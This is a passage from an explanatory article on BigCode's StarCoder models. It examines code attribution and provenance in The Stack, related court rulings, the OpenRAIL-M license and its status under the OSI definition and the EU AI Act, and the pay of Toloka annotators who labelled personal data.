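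BigCode replies that it gives users the means to credit authors. For v3, Hugging Face supplies each file's repository, the exact version it copied and the licenses it detected. BigCode also has search tools for v2. One quickly checks for long exact matches, using an index of about 70 GB, and another searches the full text of the source code for approximate matches. A programmer who gets a suspicious forty-line function from StarCoder2 can look for its source, read the license and add the notice.

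The search covers close copying, where the case for attribution is strongest, but it depends on the programmer thinking to check. Eure complained that Hugging Face's own tools did not use the attribution features and produced code without credit. The listed sources can also be wrong, so a user who follows the provenance data could credit someone who only copied the code. For each file, the v1 dataset names the repositories with the most stars, forks or issues among those that contain it. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that v2 listed a project other than the earliest known one for two-thirds of reused files.

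Some critics would have accepted training if BigCode had solved this problem. Mcc did not object to a public archive of open-source code and generally welcomed machine transformation of their work, but wanted people to follow the license. Mcc feared that developers would now withdraw their code from archives, and that less code would be preserved as a result.

### What the courts have decided

American courts have given AI developers some support. A participant in the NixOS thread quoted *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal trial judge in California ruled in 2025 that training language models on books was "quintessentially transformative" and a fair use. Another participant attributed such a ruling to the US Supreme Court but named no case. The *Bartz* judge did not extend fair use to the pirated books Anthropic kept in a permanent library, and the plaintiffs had not claimed that the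 model reproduced their books for users. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued in 2022 over the coding assistant Copilot. The trial judge dismissed their claim that Copilot unlawfully removed copyright information, because they had not shown that it produced identical copies of their work. He let them continue with a claim that the defendants had breached open-source licenses, and in 2024 he allowed an appeal on the dismissed claim. These rulings leave open whether anyone may republish unlicensed code as a training dataset, and how closely a model's output must match an MIT-licensed file before the notice has to accompany it. Even a clear victory for AI developers in the United States would not resolve the German developer's complaint.

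## The disputes over StarCoder's license and its annotators' pay, from 2023

BigCode released StarCoder in May 2023 under BigCode OpenRAIL-M, a license it had written for its models. The name is short for Open Responsible AI License, and the M stands for "model". The dispute is over the word "open", because an open-source license lets people use software for any purpose, while this one prohibits certain uses.

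### What OpenRAIL-M allows and forbids

A company may download StarCoder for free, modify it and sell the modified version. BigCode claims no rights in the code that the model generates. The company's rights under the license depend on obeying 14 restrictions, which are listed in the *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB. For example, the company may not use the model to generate malware, to give medical advice meant to replace a professional's, or to make fully automated decisions in asylum cases.

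A company that builds a coding assistant on StarCoder must use its terms of service to bind customers to the license's restrictions, or to similar ones with the same purpose. The license also treats a new model trained on StarCoder's output as a modification of StarCoder, so that model's developers must pass on the restrictions too. This works somewhat like copyleft, except that developers have to pass on restrictions instead of sharing their source code.

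StarCoder's license forbids putting generated material, expressly including code, in a public context without a clear statement that a machine produced it. An ordinary programmer who asks StarCoder for a calendar converter and publishes the resulting forty lines on GitHub would therefore have to include that statement. BigCode's FAQ on the license gives a less demanding example, in which the maker of a coding assistant should tell its users that a model writes the code.

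BigCode adapted the license from one BigScience had written for its own models. It used an interim version in December 2022 for SantaCoder, a small model that preceded StarCoder. *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, published by BigCode, lists the changes from BigScience's license, which include banning malware and no longer requiring users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. The interim version required anyone who passed the model on to impose at least the same restrictions. Version 1 was easier to combine with ordinary commercial contracts because it let companies reword the restrictions, or put them in a product's documentation if the customer's contract requires compliance with that documentation.

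BigCode kept version 1 of the license for StarCoder2 in 2024. In January 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *StarCoder* entry still listed that version for the model.

### What "open" still claims

BigCode says the license is not open source "because it has some restrictions on the use of the model". By "open" it means that anyone may obtain the model without paying royalties, use it, and share it or a modified version. OpenAI did not offer that freedom with Codex. The governance card's promise of "permissive licenses" for models is harder to defend. BigCode sorted code for The Stack v2 with ScanCode, whose license database, LicenseDB, lists OpenRAIL-M as "Proprietary Free". A repository with such a license would presumably have failed BigCode's own filter.

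The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, holds that people must be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". One practical reason is that users shouldn't have to guess whether someone will object to their use. OpenRAIL-M forbids spreading personal information "with the purpose of Harming others", and its definition of harm includes damage to a reputation. A reporter who uses a StarCoder-based tool to expose a corrupt official would probably be safe, but a hostile lawyer could argue otherwise. The license also forbids any use that breaks an applicable law, even if the law is a bad one. A programmer who writes a tool for evading censorship might therefore face prosecution and also lose the right to use the model.

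BigCode replies that a model's creators should do as much as they can to prevent harm from it, though it concedes that the list doesn't cover every harmful use. The argument is weakest for malware, because a license is unlikely to stop someone prepared to commit extortion. It is stronger for uses that may be legal in some countries, such as automated asylum decisions, because a company with lawyers would have a reason to comply. But each restriction on a lawful use moves the license further from open source.

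BigCode also points out that its source code is under Apache 2.0, so the restrictions apply to the trained model and not to the software used to make it. In principle, anyone who dislikes the restrictions could train a replacement with that code and BigCode's public dataset, but few hobbyists could afford the computing power.

The Open Source Initiative adopted a definition of open-source AI in October 2024 and found that StarCoder2 would meet it if BigCode changed the license. BLOOM and Falcon also needed only a license change. Five systems passed, including Pythia and OLMo. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because their developers had not released required components.

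The finding is favorable to BigCode but poorly documented. The initiative's list of 13 systems that volunteers had reviewed doesn't include StarCoder2. The volunteers were working from drafts of the definition, and most couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. The conclusion is still plausible, since BigCode had published the model, the training code and a detailed account of the data. A new license would not have resolved the complaints about unlicensed code in that data.

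### Who could enforce the restrictions

Some people accept use restrictions in principle but doubt that these would work. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined BigScience's license in January 2023, before BigCode had finished version 1 of its own. BigScience's license required anyone passing on the model to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but did not specify who could enforce them.

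Mitchell imagined a case in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him online. He couldn't tell whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether the company would have to. He thought legal threats could deter abuse, and described a stronger license that would let victims enforce the rules and require developers to report suspected violations. BigScience's license seemed to him more an acknowledgment of the ethical problem than a serious attempt to pursue abusers.

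Version 1 of BigCode's license partly addresses his criticism. It drops the puzzling phrase and states that the license is also a contract between the user and the licensor. BigCode requires people to accept the agreement before downloading the model, which should help the licensor enforce it against them. But someone who gets a modified copy from another company may have a contract only with that company. Version 1 doesn't expressly give victims a right to sue or require the company that supplied the copy to act. It also doesn't name the licensor, defining it only as the owners of the rights or whoever they authorize.

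### The European exemption

The license could also affect how the European Union regulates the model. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licenses qualify.

The guidelines call for use without restrictions, apart from terms about attribution and about sharing the model under the same or comparable terms. This seems at first to exclude OpenRAIL-M. However, their examples of disqualifying terms include a ban on commercial use and a requirement that companies with many users obtain a separate license, and OpenRAIL-M has neither.

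A later paragraph of the guidelines allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission, such terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. So a model with use restrictions may still qualify for the exemption.

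BigCode's bans on malware and on exploiting children would probably qualify. There is also a good case for the ban on automated asylum decisions, because it concerns fundamental rights. It is less clear that a significant risk justifies making programmers label generated code, or that a ban on breaking any law is "specific". The Commission could treat the license as open source even though the Open Source Initiative rejects it, but a regulator could also accept most of the restrictions and still find that the license as a whole fails. The question is not urgent for StarCoder2, because developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

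### Degrees of openness

BigCode's defenders can also argue that openness is a matter of degree, and that a yes-or-no test hides how much the project published. The European Open Source AI Index assesses models on 14 points. For the instruction-following version of StarCoder2, it lists something as available on 11 of them, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training code and a peer-reviewed paper. On the other three, the index found no data sheet or API, and it lists the license as not an approved open-source license.

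StarCoder also did well in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. CIO Dive reported that it scored 85 in May 2024, compared with 64 for IBM's Granite and an average of 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that 85 was the highest score in 2024.

This is strong evidence that BigCode was more transparent than its competitors, but it doesn't show whether the project treated people fairly. In Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), StarCoder earned a point because BigCode disclosed the size of its training data, and it would have earned that point even if everyone who wrote the code had objected.

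The index also covers labor. One example in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for work on its data. BigCode published enough information for outsiders to check its annotators' pay.

### The people who labelled the code

BigCode wanted to remove names, email addresses, passwords and access keys from StarCoder's training data so that the model would not repeat them. Searching for typical patterns worked well for email addresses but badly for keys. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper introducing the model, reports that in tests fewer than 4% of the strings flagged as keys really were keys. The team decided to train a detector instead, and it needed people to label examples.

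BigCode hired the annotators through Toloka, a platform that divides work into small online tasks. Hughes and colleagues wrote that they had considered annotation services with salaried employees, but found that most of the providers they reviewed would not offer enough transparency or guarantees about workers' pay. They were also in a hurry, because the whole project's schedule depended on the labels.

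Toloka's *BigCode project* (2023) describes the annotation work. Annotators first took a quiz that taught them to recognize 14 categories of sensitive information, then received tasks only in the categories they were good at. In each task, they highlighted one kind of information, such as passwords, in about 50 lines of code. Other workers checked each result three to five times. In four days, 1,399 people in 35 countries labelled 12,000 code samples.

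The annotators marked 22,950 items, of which 6,749 were names, usernames or email addresses in license headers. BigCode had asked them to label these separately because authors usually put such details in headers to get credit, so it might not need to hide them. But the detector was poor at distinguishing them from the same kinds of details elsewhere, so the team dropped the separate label and treated an author's name in a copyright line like any other name.

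### What the pay figures show

BigCode set annotators' pay at $7.30 an hour, five cents above the US federal minimum wage. It also set the standard that this rate should buy at least as much in the worker's country as $16.50, which BigCode gave as the highest US minimum wage, would buy in the United States.

BigCode set one rate for everyone and met the second standard by recruiting only in countries where a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much as in the United States, including India, Kenya, Brazil and Ukraine. No annotator was actually paid $16.50 an hour. The approach still compares well with other work on the same platform. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a research project on Ukrainian news, based its pay for Toloka workers on Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour, less than a sixth of BigCode's rate.

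Hugging Face paid for the work, and Toloka waived its fees. BigCode's governance card did not originally give a total, but a contributor, hughesthe1st, in *Added Toloka details*, later added that $39,000 had gone to the workers. Together with the other published numbers, this gives the following averages:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay per worker | $27.88 |
| Pay per code sample | $3.25 |
| Pay per task, at 206 tasks per worker | About 14 cents |
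| Most hours that $39,000 could cover at $7.30 | 5,342 |
| Hours that Toloka reported | 4,349 |
| Pay per reported hour | $8.97 |

The average was above the promised rate because of bonuses. Toloka began with what it considered a fair market price for each task, then paid bonuses to bring workers up to $7.30 an hour. When the project came in under budget, Toloka also distributed the remaining money. The average doesn't show whether every worker reached $7.30, and neither BigCode nor Toloka published the range of earnings.

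The figures also depend on what Toloka counted as working time. Partnership on AI's *data enrichment guidelines* (2022) recommend that pay per task cover the time people spend reading instructions and training. Toloka doesn't state whether its 4,349 hours include the quiz or time spent looking for tasks. If the annotators spent more than about 43 minutes each on work that Toloka didn't count, their average pay was below $7.30 an hour.

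That much uncounted work is plausible over an average of three hours. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on the treatment of people who label data, cites a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform similar to Toloka, in which counting unpaid work reduced the median wage from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. The same proportional reduction would lower BigCode's average to about $6.75, though this is only a rough estimate because Toloka's workers may have done less unpaid work. The Partnership on AI also recommends a living wage, calculated for each country, whereas BigCode used American minimum wages as its benchmark.

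### What critics of crowd work add

The published criticism concerns crowd work in general and does not single out BigCode. *CrowdWorkSheets* describes low pay and a power imbalance between workers and those who set the tasks. It cites research that found median pay of roughly $2 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25. By that standard, BigCode paid unusually well. *CrowdWorkSheets* also questions how flexible crowd work is, since workers often have to spend time searching for tasks. BigCode's team had emphasized that Toloka workers could work when and where they liked.

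The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) criticized Toloka more directly. It reported that people on such platforms often earned pennies per task, and found Toloka jobs that involved marking human bodies in security-camera images. BigCode's tasks also paid pennies, but they took less than a minute each on average, so the hourly pay was much better than the per-task rate suggests. The reporting is a reason to distrust Toloka's general assurances about fair treatment, but it is weaker evidence about a project for which the client set an hourly rate.

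Independent ratings do not settle the dispute over pay, because Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates online labor platforms, did not include Toloka among the 16 it rated. It found evidence at only four of them that most workers earned at least their local minimum wage. Amazon Mechanical Turk scored zero out of ten overall, and Appen, another data-labelling platform, scored three. These low scores do support BigCode's complaint that it was hard to find a provider with good guarantees.

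Workers seemed pleased with the project in a survey that 519 of them completed. BigCode's team reported an average answer of 4.92 out of 5 on whether they would like to join a similar one. But the respondents were only 37% of the workforce, and people who disliked the tasks were probably less likely to finish the survey. High ratings on Toloka also don't require high pay. Workers gave the Ukrainian news project 4.98 out of 5 on a rating that covered payment, even though its rates were based on $1.12 an hour. They may have been comparing it with the other jobs on offer, and a favorable comparison with those jobs is weak support for the claim, in Hugging Face's description of the labelled dataset, that its annotators were "fairly paid".

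The work also raised the question of whether the programmers whose code the annotators read had consented. Toloka acknowledged concerns about showing people's personal data to a crowd, but replied that the code was already public and under permissive licenses. However, a person who leaves a password in a public file hasn't agreed to let strangers look for it, and a dataset that marks exactly where each password is would be more useful to a thief than the original code. BigCode recognized this danger and gives researchers access to the labelled files only case by case. It also promised to remove the code of people who opt out of The Stack.
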